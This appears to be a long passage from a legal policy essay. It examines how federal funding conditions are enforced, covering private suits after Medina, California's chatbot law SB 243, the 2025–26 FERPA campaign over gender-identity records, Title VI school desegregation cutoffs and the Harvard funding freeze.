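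Two years later, *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) showed how much that wording matters. South Carolina had removed Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid program because its clinics performed abortions. Julie Edwards, a patient with diabetes, wanted to keep going there and sued under a provision that lets Medicaid patients use any qualified provider. The Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three.

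| Federal law | Key wording | Can individuals sue under Section 1983? |
|---|---|---|
| FERPA's disclosure rules | "No funds shall be made available" to a school with a certain "policy or practice" | No (2002) |
| Nursing home law | A resident's "right to be free from" unnecessary restraints | Yes (2023) |
| Medicaid's choice of provider | "Any individual eligible for medical assistance" may obtain it from any qualified provider | No (2025) |

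Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, accepted that the Medicaid provision benefits patients but held that it does not clearly give them a right. He noted that the nursing home law gives residents "the right to choose a personal attending physician", which showed that Congress knew how to create such a right. A statute must use clear "rights-creating terms" and focus unmistakably on people like the plaintiff. Even then, a suit may fail if Congress has provided a more specific remedy in place of Section 1983.

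The justices also disagreed about funding cutoffs. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the health department rarely withholds Medicaid money, because a cutoff would hurt the patients. Gorsuch replied that the Court had already rejected the idea that a cutoff is too massive to be a realistic remedy, and called it "the typical remedy" for a broken condition. He was right about the legal default, but half a century of FERPA without a known cutoff suggests that the typical remedy can go unused. His better answer was that Congress can add other remedies if it finds the existing ones too weak.

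Vasser (2026) argues in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* that the decision in effect overturned *Thiboutot*. That goes a little too far, since nursing home residents can still sue. But by the majority's count, the Court had allowed Section 1983 suits under only three sets of spending provisions since 1981, and the majority told lower courts to disregard the Court's reasoning in two of those cases.

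### A clause that fails and a clause that passes

Suppose Congress wants to stop schools that take federal money from suspending pupils on the word of an AI system alone. A drafter who copied FERPA might write:

> No funds under this Act shall be made available to a school district that has a policy or practice of suspending pupils on the basis of an automated system's output without review by a school employee.

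This would fail for the same reasons as FERPA. It tells an official when to withhold money, and it concerns a district's general practice. A pupil whom a district had wrongly suspended could only complain to the agency. A drafter who copied the nursing home law might write:

> **Rights of pupils.** Each pupil has the right not to be suspended on the basis of an automated system's output unless a school employee has first reviewed the case. A school district that accepts funds under this Act must protect this right.

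This wording should pass because it names the right, the person who holds it and the recipient who must respect it. A compromise such as "any pupil facing suspension may obtain review by a school employee" would probably fail, since it follows the Medicaid wording in *Medina*.

Even the second clause would not reach every recipient, because Section 1983 covers only people and bodies that act with state authority, and a software company with a federal grant usually does not. Congress could solve this by expressly allowing pupils to sue any recipient that violates the right and stating what they can recover. For pupils to sue a state, the law would also have to make clear that the state waives its immunity by taking the money.

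### The case for and against private suits

The main advantage of a private suit is that it does not depend on an agency's willingness to act. An injured person does not have to weigh the harm a sanction might do to other pupils, and a change of administration does not end the case. Private suits can therefore raise the chance of a sanction in the expected-cost formula even when the agency does nothing. They also compensate the victim, which a funding cutoff never does, and produce rulings from which other schools can learn what the law requires.

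Gorsuch accepted in *Medina* that private suits can push states to meet their obligations, but he warned that they also divert money and attention from public services. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leaked file costs a family $600 in provable losses and that each side's lawyer charges $40,000. If the family must pay its own lawyer, it will not sue. If a losing school must pay both lawyers, the $600 injury can cost it $80,600, much of which might otherwise have paid for teaching.

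Courts may also issue conflicting rulings, as Rehnquist feared, and a school that cannot predict them may refuse reasonable requests for information. However, appeals courts can settle such conflicts over time, whereas they have paid little attention to FERPA's vaguest terms since 2002.

Standing is another obstacle, because a person who sues in federal court must show a concrete injury, and a broken rule is not always enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims by the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses, but not by the other 6,332, whose files contained the same error. By that reasoning, a parent whose child's file reached a stranger would probably have standing, but one who never received the annual FERPA notice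 probably would not. Parents also cannot sue over a misuse they never discover.

### California's chatbot law

California has put a private right of action into an AI law that regulates companies directly and does not depend on public money. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. They must also have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

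Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum sum and the fees make small claims worth bringing. The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law provides no civil penalties, so enforcement under the law itself depends on injured users. By contrast, an agency enforces FERPA, and private parties cannot sue under it.

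The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* reports that the private right of action has drawn attention because it could lead to large damages claims. Their size will depend largely on how courts count violations, which the law does not define. If each missed reminder is a violation, a teenager who should have received two a day for 100 days could claim $200,000, provided the failures caused an injury.

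No reported suit appears to have relied on SB 243 by early December 2026. The law is less than a year old, and it leaves injured users free to bring other claims, such as negligence. In one San Francisco case, a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes his complaint as about missing safeguards and does not mention SB 243.

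California has already passed a second statute, SB 1119, that replaces the law's rules for minors with much broader duties, most of which begin on July 1, 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Under the June version of the bill, public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *SB 1119*). Children who suffered actual harm could sue for actual and punitive damages, but with no $1,000 minimum, so a child with a small provable loss would have depended more on a prosecutor's willingness to act.

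## FERPA since 2025: funding threats and a federal lawsuit

Families cannot sue under FERPA, so the law's effect depends on which violations the education secretary chooses to pursue. In March 2025 Secretary Linda McMahon took up the question of whether schools may keep a pupil's gender identity from the pupil's parents, an issue that already divided the states.

Iowa and Indiana require schools to tell parents when a minor asks to go by different pronouns. Many public schools in other states forbid staff to tell parents without the pupil's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Schools have generally adopted these policies to protect pupils who have not told their families. Parents who challenged one such policy told the Supreme Court that nearly 6,000 schools had similar ones. Some schools also draw up a "gender support plan", which can record the pupil's chosen name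 and pronouns, bathroom arrangements, and whether the parents know, according to Gibbs in *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information*.

On March 28, 2025, the department sent state and local education officials a letter about FERPA. It objected to schools that write such plans but treat them as separate from the "official student record", so that parents who ask for their child's file do not see them. The department wrote that FERPA allows no such distinction, but conceded that "FERPA does not provide an affirmative obligation for schools to inform parents" of anything, even what the records contain. The State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relied heavily on that sentence.

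| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 27–28, 2025 | The department sends its letter and opens investigations of the California and Maine education departments |
| January 28, 2026 | The department finds that California's education department violated FERPA |
| February 11–12, 2026 | California sues and obtains a restraining order |
| April 17, 2026 | The department finds that four Kansas school districts violated federal law |
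| June 2026 | The department announces a partnership with the Justice Department |
| July 2026 | The department acts against districts in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, and Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| September 1, 2026 | The Justice Department sues the Kansas City, Kansas, school district |
| November 2026 | The department opens investigations of five more districts |
| December 2, 2026 | The Justice Department issues a legal opinion backing parents' access |

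### The case against California

According to LA School Report, the California investigation began with a request from Julie Hamill, a conservative lawyer who has since become an assistant U.S. attorney. The privacy office reached its finding in ten months, faster than in any investigation it completed in fiscal 2017.

In its findings letter, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) described districts that kept two sets of records. San Francisco's rules listed "keeping a student's unofficial record separate from the official record" as a way to protect privacy. A form in the Mt. Diablo district let students choose where the school stored their plan, and suggested that parents could see only the main file. In Glendale, an assistant superintendent told staff in a training video to put the plans in a separate desk drawer. School administrators also asked Aeries, whose software many California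 schools use to manage student data, for features that would hide name changes from parents.

The department held the state responsible for these practices. For eight years, until at least December 2024, the state education department's website had advised schools to keep records of a transgender pupil's birth name separate from other records, for instance in a locked cabinet. It also told schools that, with rare exceptions, they had to respect a pupil's wish not to have their parents told. In 2023 the state's attorney general sued the Chino Valley district, which had decided to tell parents within three days when a child asked to change their name or pronouns. Chino Valley's superintendent told the investigators that staff would be much less likely to evade FERPA without the state's guidance. The district was not a neutral source, since the state had sued it, but the old website advice supports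 his account.

The department's legal argument starts from FERPA's broad definition of education records, which includes files that a school calls unofficial. Congress made several exceptions, such as a teacher's private notes, but none covers gender identity. FERPA also denies money to a school with a policy that "effectively prevents" parents from inspecting records. The department argued that California pressed its schools into adopting such policies and broke the law itself by passing federal money on to those schools.

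The department demanded six corrective actions and asked for a reply within two weeks. California had to announce that parents could inspect gender support plans on request, collect certifications from its districts, monitor their compliance with FERPA, and add material approved by the privacy office to its teacher training. The state also had to promise in writing to allow districts' "pro-parental notification approaches".

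According to the letter, California could still draw about $4.8 billion in federal education money. It cited the secretary's power to end funding but did not announce a cutoff. California took the letter as a threat to all its federal education money, which the state put at $4.9 billion a year.

### California's answer

California sued on February 11, the day its reply was due. On February 12 it obtained a restraining order, which temporarily keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides.

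California's main argument is that FERPA gives parents access when they ask but does not require schools to volunteer information. Its 2024 law, AB 1955, stops districts from forcing staff to reveal a pupil's gender identity "unless otherwise required by state or federal law". The state says the two laws do not conflict because a parent who requests the file must receive it. Education Week (2026) reported that California also told the Supreme Court, in a separate case, that AB 1955 lets districts allow employees to tell parents if they choose.

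California added that the department had not identified any parent whose valid request a school had refused. Under FERPA, only schools with a policy of denying access risk losing funding, and they can keep it if they substantially comply, so the state argued that the department had not proved a violation. It also objected that the department was focusing on one group of students and one kind of record. The American Civil Liberties Union agrees with the state that FERPA requires schools to give parents access to records on request, but not to notify them unprompted.

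The department replied that California's reasons for secrecy apply whether or not a parent has asked. If telling a mother about her child's gender identity violates the child's privacy, so does giving her the file. For years the state had cited the child's privacy to districts as the reason for secrecy, usually without mentioning FERPA.

The department has the stronger case on the records. LeRoy Rooker, who oversaw FERPA at the department for 21 years, told Chalkbeat (*Schools must share child gender identity info with parents*, 2025) that written records about gender identity are education records and that this was not a new interpretation. The lack of a refused request is also weaker evidence than California suggests, because parents who do not know that a second file exists will not ask for it, and a school that stores the file where an ordinary request will not reach it may "effectively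 prevent" access without refusing a request.

California has the stronger case on notification. Rooker said that FERPA does not require schools to tell parents about a change in gender identity, or to reveal information they have never written down. Most student privacy experts think the department is misreading the law on this point, according to LA School Report. When the department demanded that California allow "pro-parental notification approaches," it was therefore asking for something that its own March 2025 letter had put outside FERPA. A state may have good reasons to let districts notify parents, but it did not promise to do so when it accepted the money.

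On the day it sued, California told its schools that parents could inspect support plans containing information about gender identity. The U.S. Department of Education had asked for such a notice in June 2025, and the state had refused, saying FERPA did not make it responsible for giving districts legal opinions about particular documents. California probably reversed its position because of the threat to its funding. Even a 1 percent chance of losing $4.9 billion has an expected cost of $49 million, while a letter to schools costs almost nothing. But by January 2026 the department had decided that such a notice was no longer enough. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that it was unclear whether the notice had settled the matter, and in late July the department demanded that California and Washington State clarify their plans to revise their policies.

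### Mirabelli v. Bonta

While the two governments argued over FERPA, parents in California won a court order that didn't rely on it. Two teachers started the case, Mirabelli v. Bonta, in the Escondido district, where the district's lawyers had told staff not to reveal a pupil's gender identity without the pupil's permission, even if a parent asked directly. Parents joined the case, and in December 2025 a federal district court issued an injunction covering schools across the state. In 2026 the Supreme Court partly reinstated that injunction while the appeal continued.

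The justices found that the state's policies probably violated the parents' constitutional rights to guide their children's religious development and to direct their children's upbringing and education. The ruling was not a final decision, because it came on the Court's emergency docket, where the justices act quickly and before the lower courts have finished.

A constitutional claim can reach further than FERPA because it concerns what a school conceals from parents, whether or not a record exists. If a teacher knows that a girl goes by a boy's name in class but nobody has written it down, FERPA gives her parents nothing to inspect. The constitutional right also does not depend on federal money, so California cannot escape it by declining a grant or arguing that the condition was unclear when it accepted one. However, private schools generally do not have to respect constitutional rights,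 but those that take money from the department must follow FERPA.

Mirabelli also shows that private plaintiffs can get results before a regulator does. The parents obtained an order against the state's policies while the department was still exchanging letters with California and facing a lawsuit over its threat. They could do so only because a constitutional right covered their complaint.

### A lawsuit instead of a cutoff

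The department next pursued individual school districts. In April 2026 it found that four Kansas districts had violated federal law. In June it announced it would work with the Justice Department, and in July it turned to districts in Maryland and Michigan. It gave Ann Arbor until August 10 to explain why it should not face enforcement, according to Berkemeyer's *Trump Admin Takes Action Against School Districts Hiding ‘Transgender Status’ From Parents*.

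The department accused Anne Arundel County's school district in Maryland of classifying pupils' gender identity as confidential medical information that staff could not share with parents, and warned of the "potential loss of federal funding". The district gave way and removed language that told staff not to disclose a pupil's gender identity unless the law required it (Lumpkin, 2026, *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*).

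Kansas City, Kansas, one of the four Kansas districts, did not satisfy the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Kansas City, Kansas Public Schools* (2026) describes an internal document with instructions for staff to develop plans for pupils' gender transitions without informing parents or seeking their consent. The government argues that the policy violates FERPA and PPRA and seeks an injunction against it.

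No report shows that the department had withheld any money under FERPA by early December 2026. Lumpkin's article, published the day after the Justice Department's legal opinion, describes investigations, threats and lawsuits but no lost funds. This evidence is again indirect, but it is stronger than for earlier decades because the department now publicizes each step. The department issued a press release when it opened an investigation, so it would surely have announced a cutoff.

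The Justice Department has said that it sued after extensive efforts to get the district to comply, but it has not explained why it sought an injunction instead of cutting off funding. The reasons are probably practical. A cutoff would take money from the pupils whose parents the government says it is defending, while an injunction would end the policy directly and leave the budget alone. Withholding money also takes a long time. Suing in Kansas let the government choose its target and present its case first, whereas in California the threat of a cutoff alone led to a lawsuit in which the department had to defend itself.

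The Justice Department called the Kansas suit "first-of-its-kind". It is the first to try to make a school district open gender-identity records to parents, but the government had already won a FERPA injunction more than two decades earlier, when it sued Miami University to keep records closed. The Education Department cited the Miami ruling in its letter to California to show that FERPA's definition of education records does not depend on their content.

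The older ruling does not bind courts in Kansas, which is in a different federal circuit. The district could therefore argue that FERPA only sets the terms for receiving money and does not itself forbid anything. The Justice Department did not mention any parent whose request for records the district had refused when it announced the suit. The department would have to show that the district's policy prevents access in practice, a question that also arises in California.

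The PPRA claim raises a different difficulty. The government treats at least some of the questions in gender plans as covered by the law's consent rule, which applies when a school requires a pupil to answer. Pupils often ask for the plans themselves, so a school could argue that it did not require them to take part. O'Neil (2026), in *FIRST OF ITS KIND*, an article for the conservative *Daily Signal*, called the suit a test of a "novel use" of education law, though both statutes are decades old.

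### The legal opinion and the clear-notice rule

On December 2, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion on FERPA and the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA). The office concluded that schools cannot use FERPA to withhold gender-identity records from parents, and that schools need parents' consent for surveys that reveal such information. In *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*, AASA, the national association of school superintendents, interpreted the opinion as a sign of more enforcement to come.

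The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Its main conclusion about FERPA, that schools must furnish the records to parents "upon request", is narrower than the public argument suggests. California says the same, so on paper the two governments now agree that schools must give a written plan to a parent who asks for it. They still disagree about how much a state may discourage schools from telling parents who have not asked, and about how much proof the department needs before it can threaten a state's funding.

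The clear-notice rule fits that division. FERPA plainly lets parents inspect their children's records, and California certified in October 2025 that it would comply with federal law, so it could hardly claim that this duty surprised it. But nothing in FERPA requires a state to let districts adopt notification policies, which is why California describes that demand as a new condition. The state would have a harder time proving coercion. The $4.9 billion is a percent or two of a state budget of more than $300 billion, far below the share that the Supreme Court found coercive in the Medicaid case.

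The Justice Department has had a similar dispute with states over transgender athletes. Education Week reported that California sued in 2025 after the department demanded that it certify compliance with the administration's view that transgender girls may not compete in girls' sports. Courts ruled against the department on this issue in California on August 31, 2026, and in Maine in early December. These disputes concern Title IX, whose ban on discrimination "on the basis of sex" does not mention transgender athletes. Under the clear-notice rule, a state can argue that taking federal money did not commit it to excluding them, particularly when earlier administrations interpreted the same words differently.

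The rulings give recipients a reason to contest a funding threat when an administration relies on a new interpretation of an old condition. An agency can revive a sanction without a new law, but its position is weaker if it also changes what recipients must do. The rulings do not decide how courts should read FERPA, whose right of access is much more explicit.

### Reviving an unused threat

The secretary had the same powers in 2024, and Congress did not amend FERPA to make this campaign possible. When the Kansas suit began, McMahon said the two laws "went unenforced" for decades. Her remark was partly an attack on her predecessors, but the slow investigations and lack of any known funding cutoffs support much of it.

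The department has investigated at least 14 state agencies and school districts over gender-identity records since March 2025. In May 2022, its privacy office had only two self-initiated investigations under way. The comparison is rough because parents' complaints may have prompted some of the recent cases, but few districts could have missed the department's new interest.

The results suggest that recipients take the threat seriously even though the department has not carried it out. Anne Arundel changed its rules, and California sent the notice it had refused to send eight months earlier. But California also went to court, and the Kansas City district held out until the government sued. A threat backed by public attention and government lawyers can thus move some recipients, while others may still fight, especially when they believe the agency has overstated the law.

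The revival of enforcement is also selective. In the expected-cost formula, the chance of a sanction has risen sharply for a district that keeps a gender support plan from parents, but not visibly for one that posts pupils' disciplinary records online. California sees the focus on transgender pupils as evidence of discrimination, while the department sees it as a response to a serious violation of parents' rights. Either way, a district deciding how to spend its compliance budget learns more from the government's choice of cases than from the text of the law.

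Such a threat may not last, because the next secretary could drop these cases. Some districts may therefore wait for a new administration instead of changing their rules, and others may change them now and change them back later. A court order in Kansas would last longer, because it would bind the district until a court lifted it.

### What ordinary complainants gained

In March 2025 McMahon also told the U.S. Department of Education to make clearing the backlog of FERPA complaints a priority. The department said the backlog had accumulated under President Biden, but the privacy office had long delays well before his term. Clearing the backlog would help ordinary complainants if staff issued prompt findings, but not if they simply closed old files. The order does not show which happened, and the department's announcements about gender identity are poor evidence because they cover cases it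 singled out.

The new campaign has done little for the mother whose son's disciplinary file went to another family. Her complaint is about disclosure, not access, and the office can do no more for her than it could before 2025. Her case might even take longer if caseworkers are busy with investigations the secretary has prioritized.

A government victory in Kansas would give the Justice Department a second precedent for asking a court to enforce FERPA. The department could use it against larger disclosure problems, such as a district that routinely shares records improperly. In 2021, for example, the department opened an investigation into whether the Pasco County school district in Florida had broken federal law by giving pupils' information to the sheriff. If that kind of sharing violated FERPA, an injunction could stop it, but the government would still have to choose to bring the case.

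The Education Department may be less willing to pursue some disclosure cases than others. Schools now have to decide how to respond when immigration agents ask for pupils' records. FERPA allows, but does not require, disclosure in response to a lawfully issued subpoena. The Congressional Research Service notes that an immigration agency's own subpoena might qualify, while some schools may insist on a court order. A family that believes a school gave immigration agents too much would have to complain to the Education Department, which is part of the same administration as those agents.

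Congress could reduce that dependence by letting parents sue. The Parental Rights Relief Act, introduced in the House in 2025, would do this by adding a private right of action to FERPA. Courts could declare a violation, issue injunctions and award lawyers' fees. These remedies would help parents who want to see a hidden file or stop a continuing disclosure. They would do less for the mother in the email example, because the Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill does not mention damages, and an injunction cannot undo a disclosure that the other family has already read.

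## Title VI of the Civil Rights Act: when school funding was cut off

Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the government cut off federal money to about 200 school districts in seven years, in a campaign aimed mainly at segregated schools in the South. By contrast, no school is known to have lost its federal money under FERPA.

The Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, but ten years later fewer than 1 percent of Black pupils in the average southern district attended a school with any white pupils. Congress then made nondiscrimination a condition of federal aid through Title VI, and Title I of a 1965 education law offered schools large new grants for teaching poor children. To receive these grants, a segregated district needed either a court order to desegregate or a desegregation plan acceptable to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the Education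 Department's predecessor.

### How a cutoff worked

Before cutting off funds under Title VI, an agency must first try persuasion, then give the recipient notice and the chance of a hearing, make a formal finding of discrimination, and report to Congress. It can cut off funds only to the program in which it found the discrimination. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 20 school cases in 1972 and recorded how long each step took.

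| Step | Rule | The 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | HEW had to conclude that voluntary means had failed | 15 to 48 months, 33 on average |
| Notice | The district had at least 20 days to ask for a hearing | 17 districts had hearings |
| Hearing | An independent examiner ruled on the evidence | 12 of the 17 rulings went to appeal |
| Appeal | A panel of outside lawyers and academics decided, with no time limit | About six months on average |
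| Report to Congress | The cutoff took effect 30 days after HEW reported it | 11 cases got this far, and seven districts lost their money |

GAO picked the cases that had gone furthest, so they probably took longer than most. They were among 201 cases that HEW began after May 1968. In that group, 63 districts complied without a hearing, 100 during the hearing or appeal stages, and four after HEW had reported them to Congress. Most of the rest were still pending at the end of 1971. All seven districts that lost their money got it back, after 6 to 445 days. Three had submitted acceptable plans, and four had come under court orders.

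GAO counted 545 proceedings and 202 cutoffs between 1964 and 1971, and all but one of the 202 districts later complied. A federal judge put the number of proceedings at about 600 by March 1970. Subtracting the later group of 201 proceedings and 7 cutoffs from GAO's totals leaves 344 earlier proceedings, of which 195, or more than half, ended in a cutoff. A district that received a notice in 1967 had good reason to think that HEW would cut off its funding.

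HEW could act faster under a smaller program, the Emergency School Assistance Program, which began in August 1970 and gave districts grants to help with the costs of desegregating. A district that broke its promises could lose only that grant, but it could not commit any more of the money once the examiner ruled against it. By the end of 1971, HEW had brought 23 discrimination cases under the program, and six had ended in a cutoff, compared with seven of 201 under Title VI, where every step gave the district another chance to settle.

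### The 1966 targets

HEW's first guidelines, in 1965, were vague, and a district could qualify by moving a handful of Black pupils into white schools. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (1966) found that many districts had agreed to desegregate, but that very few Black children in the Deep South attended school with white children.

In March 1966 HEW replaced this with numerical goals, which depended on the share of a district's Black pupils already in desegregated schools.

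| Share in 1965 | Goal for 1966 |
|---|---|
| 8 to 9 percent | Double it |
| 4 to 5 percent | Triple it |
| Below 4 percent | A proportionally larger increase |
| None | A "substantial start" |

A district with 1,000 Black pupils, 45 of them in mixed schools, would therefore have needed about 135 in mixed schools the next year. Districts also had to start mixing their teaching staffs. By the fall of 1966, HEW had delayed or ended funding for more than 20 percent of southern districts.

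HEW could not apply the goals strictly because it lacked figures on Black enrollment. *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) checks the results in South Carolina, where the records allow it. Every district that met the goals received its money on time, but only about 28 percent of those that seemed to miss them had their money held back. HEW needed the Justice Department's agreement to act, and Justice pursued only cases in which the district's plan was badly designed or local intimidation had made the plan meaningless.

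### How much the money mattered

Southern districts were under several pressures at once in the mid-1960s, including the threat of lawsuits and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. To isolate the effect of the grants, Cascio and colleagues used a quirk in the formula for Title I money:

**district's grant = number of poor children × half the state's average spending per pupil**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two districts each have 400 poor children. The district in a state that spends $1,200 per pupil has $240,000 at stake, while the one in a state that spends $2,000 has $400,000. The second district has more to lose by staying segregated, even though both have the same number of poor children. The economists collected archival records for 916 districts in ten southern states and tested whether the gap in desegregation between poorer and richer districts varied with the amount of money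 at stake.

Larger federal grants led districts to desegregate more, but only within a narrow range. Each extra $100 per pupil in grant money, in 2007 dollars, made a district 8.4 percentage points less likely to have under 2 percent of its Black pupils in mixed schools (token desegregation) and 12.9 points more likely to have between 2 and 6 percent. The size of the grant had no detectable effect above 6 percent. Most districts needed less than 10 percent to satisfy HEW, so they seem to have done just enough to keep the money.

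The average district had $277 per pupil at stake. The study estimates that this moved about 23 in every 100 districts beyond token desegregation, a little over a third of the change between 1964 and 1966. Moving the average district would have taken about $1,200 per pupil, which was 72 percent of what southern schools spent on each pupil and more than four times what the government was offering. The grants presumably worked best where opposition was already weaker.

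The design is persuasive because the same grants did not predict which districts had desegregated in 1964, before the money existed. But it measures only the effect of having more or less money at stake in 1966, not the effect of the program's existence. It also can't measure the effect of HEW's stricter demands in later years, because Congress changed the formula in 1967.

Court orders eventually achieved much more, but in 1966 they required less than HEW did. The median district under a court order had 2.5 percent of its Black pupils in mixed schools, compared with 5.6 percent in other districts, and some districts had gone to court hoping for easier terms. Then in 1968 the Supreme Court required districts to eliminate their separate systems, drawing on HEW's guidelines for grants. Districts with more money at stake in 1966 were no more integrated than others by 1968, but the grants did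 spare the courts some cases. Each additional $100 at stake made a district 9 percentage points less likely to be under a court order in 1968 and 10 points less likely in 1970, though this effect had also faded by 1972.

### Why districts believed the threat

The enforcer's dilemma was milder in 1966 because Title I money was new, and HEW could withhold a grant without closing classes that had depended on it for years. The rules also let HEW hold back money for new programs while a case was pending, though it had to keep paying for established ones, so a district seeking its first grants felt the loss at once. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, gave the government similar leverage over hospitals. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* credits conditions on Medicare and Medicaid money with helping to desegregate hospitals in the South. HEW lost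 this advantage with schools as the grants became a regular part of their budgets.

The targets also let a superintendent estimate whether the district was likely to lose its funding. FERPA's "policy or practice" test has no such figure.

A district could not stay segregated just by refusing federal money, because the Justice Department or Black families could still sue. This made it harder for a state to protect its districts by replacing their federal grants. Alabama's governor, George Wallace, offered state money to replace the grants of districts that defied the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), but courts could still order those districts to desegregate. A school that gave up federal money to escape FERPA, however, would no longer have to protect student records unless a state privacy law required it.

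President Lyndon Johnson usually backed HEW, but his support had limits. In 1965 HEW withheld school funds from Chicago over racial discrimination. Mayor Richard Daley, a powerful ally of the president, confronted Johnson about it at a bill-signing ceremony, and Johnson ordered the money restored, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. Southern superintendents could take the threat of losing funds seriously partly because Johnson depended less on their mayors.

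### How the cutoffs stopped

Cascio and colleagues attribute the end of the cutoffs to Richard Nixon's administration, which took office in 1969 and stopped withholding money as part of its "Southern Strategy" to win over white southern voters. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights warned in 1969 that HEW had far too few people for the work, and that abandoning uniform standards had made the shortage worse. But the shortage does not explain why new cases then stopped so suddenly. In *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia listed 44 cutoffs in the 1968–69 school year, two in 1969–70, and none after the summer of 1970. HEW began nearly 100 proceedings in 1969, but none between March 1970 and February 1971.

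Desegregation still sped up, largely because of the courts. In eleven southern states, the share of Black pupils in majority-white schools rose from 18 percent in 1968 to 43 percent in 1971–72. About 640 districts in the southern and border states were under desegregation orders by the time of the ruling. HEW reported that 113 other districts had gone back on their approved plans by the 1970–71 school year, but it began proceedings against only seven.

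Black students and taxpayers sued HEW for failing to enforce the law. Judge John Pratt ruled for them in February 1973, and the full appeals court upheld almost all of his order that June. HEW argued that it could decide how to enforce Title VI and had chosen to rely on persuasion. The D.C. Circuit's *Adams v. Richardson* (1973) rejected this argument, mainly because Congress had "authorized and directed" agencies to act and had told them how. HEW was also paying schools that broke the law, which went beyond overlooking violations. The judges accepted that HEW should try persuasion first, but held that it had to move on to enforcement if a district did not respond within a reasonable time.

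The order required HEW to begin enforcement proceedings against 74 districts that had broken their plans or otherwise failed to comply, and against 42 others whose schools still looked segregated. HEW had to ask 85 more to explain the racial imbalance in their schools. It also had to set up enforcement for vocational and special schools, monitor districts under court order as far as its staff allowed, and report regularly to the plaintiffs. Ten states with segregated college systems had 120 days to submit plans, and HEW had to act if it had not accepted a state's plan within another 180 days. The order did not cut off any money, but the proceedings it required could lead to a cutoff.

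Even that was hard to enforce. In *Adams v. Weinberger* (1975), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that twenty-five months later, 39 of the 85 districts were still unresolved and HEW had not begun proceedings against any of them. Suits like this have also become harder to win. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, though it left open a possible exception for agencies that abandon their duties altogether.

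### Pasachoff's case for more cutoffs

Pasachoff uses the southern schools as her main example in defending the funding cutoff. She argues that the cutoff matters more now because the Supreme Court, in the FERPA case and others, has made private suits so difficult.

She thinks a cutoff should be in proportion to the violation and should give the recipient a reason to change. An agency should therefore not withhold program money because of a clumsy administrator, one dishonest employee, or a recipient trying in good faith to meet a hard condition. Cutoffs suit recipients that fail for years through poor management, dispute what a condition means, or refuse to comply because they disagree with it. They also suit duties within the recipient's control better than goals that nobody quite knows how to reach. By this standard, a cutoff would be justified for Agora's blanket waiver of FERPA rights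 but not for the one misdirected email in the mother's complaint.

Critics say that cutoffs violate state autonomy. Pasachoff replies that treating states as responsible parties means holding them to agreements they chose to make, and that many violations come from bad administration, not from a policy the state wants to defend. A state that does object can make its case in public and try to get the law changed. The argument is convincing only when the condition was clear from the start, and California disputes in its FERPA case that it was.

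In response to the argument that grant offices lack the will or staff to police recipients, she proposes that agencies separate the staff who award grants from those who enforce the conditions, and publish compliance information so that outsiders can press for action. Publishing this information costs little, but separate enforcement staff still need a leader who wants to cut off funds, as HEW's experience after 1969 shows.

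She answers the political objection by arguing that politicians do not all side with the recipient. One senator may defend the home state's grant while another is happy to see a rival's administration embarrassed. But Chicago shows that a single well-placed ally can be enough to stop a cutoff.

Recipients can also avoid a condition by giving up the grant. Pasachoff concedes this, noting that the District of Columbia gave up a grant for homeless children in the 1990s after a court ordered it to meet the grant's conditions. She replies that any form of enforcement carries the same risk. That is true of most grants, but much less so of school segregation, where the duty remained after the money was gone. The 201 districts that came back into compliance are strong evidence that cutoffs can work, but they do not show that cutoffs would work as well when a recipient can escape the duty by giving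 up the grant.

### Cuts without the procedure

Since 2025 the government has tried to take back large sums quickly, and courts have stopped it in several cases. That year it froze more than $2.2 billion in research funding at Harvard University. It accused the university of tolerating antisemitism and pressed for many changes in how Harvard was run. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Research Funding Cuts Are Illegal, Judge Rules* reported that in September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ordered the government to restore the money.

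Burroughs found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Harvard for protected speech, and that it had not followed Title VI's procedures. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *President and Fellows of Harvard College v. Department of Health and Human* (2025), she also found that the agencies had failed to explain how freezing research grants would reduce antisemitism, or to consider the cost of halting the research. Title VI addresses the same mismatch between a violation and the money withheld by limiting cutoffs to the program where the discrimination occurred.

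Higher Ed Dive reported that her final judgment, in October 2025, barred the government from ending or withholding Harvard's grants in retaliation for speech. It also barred the government from doing so over alleged discrimination without following the steps that civil rights law requires. The government appealed in December. By then, Harvard had received most of the money it was owed.
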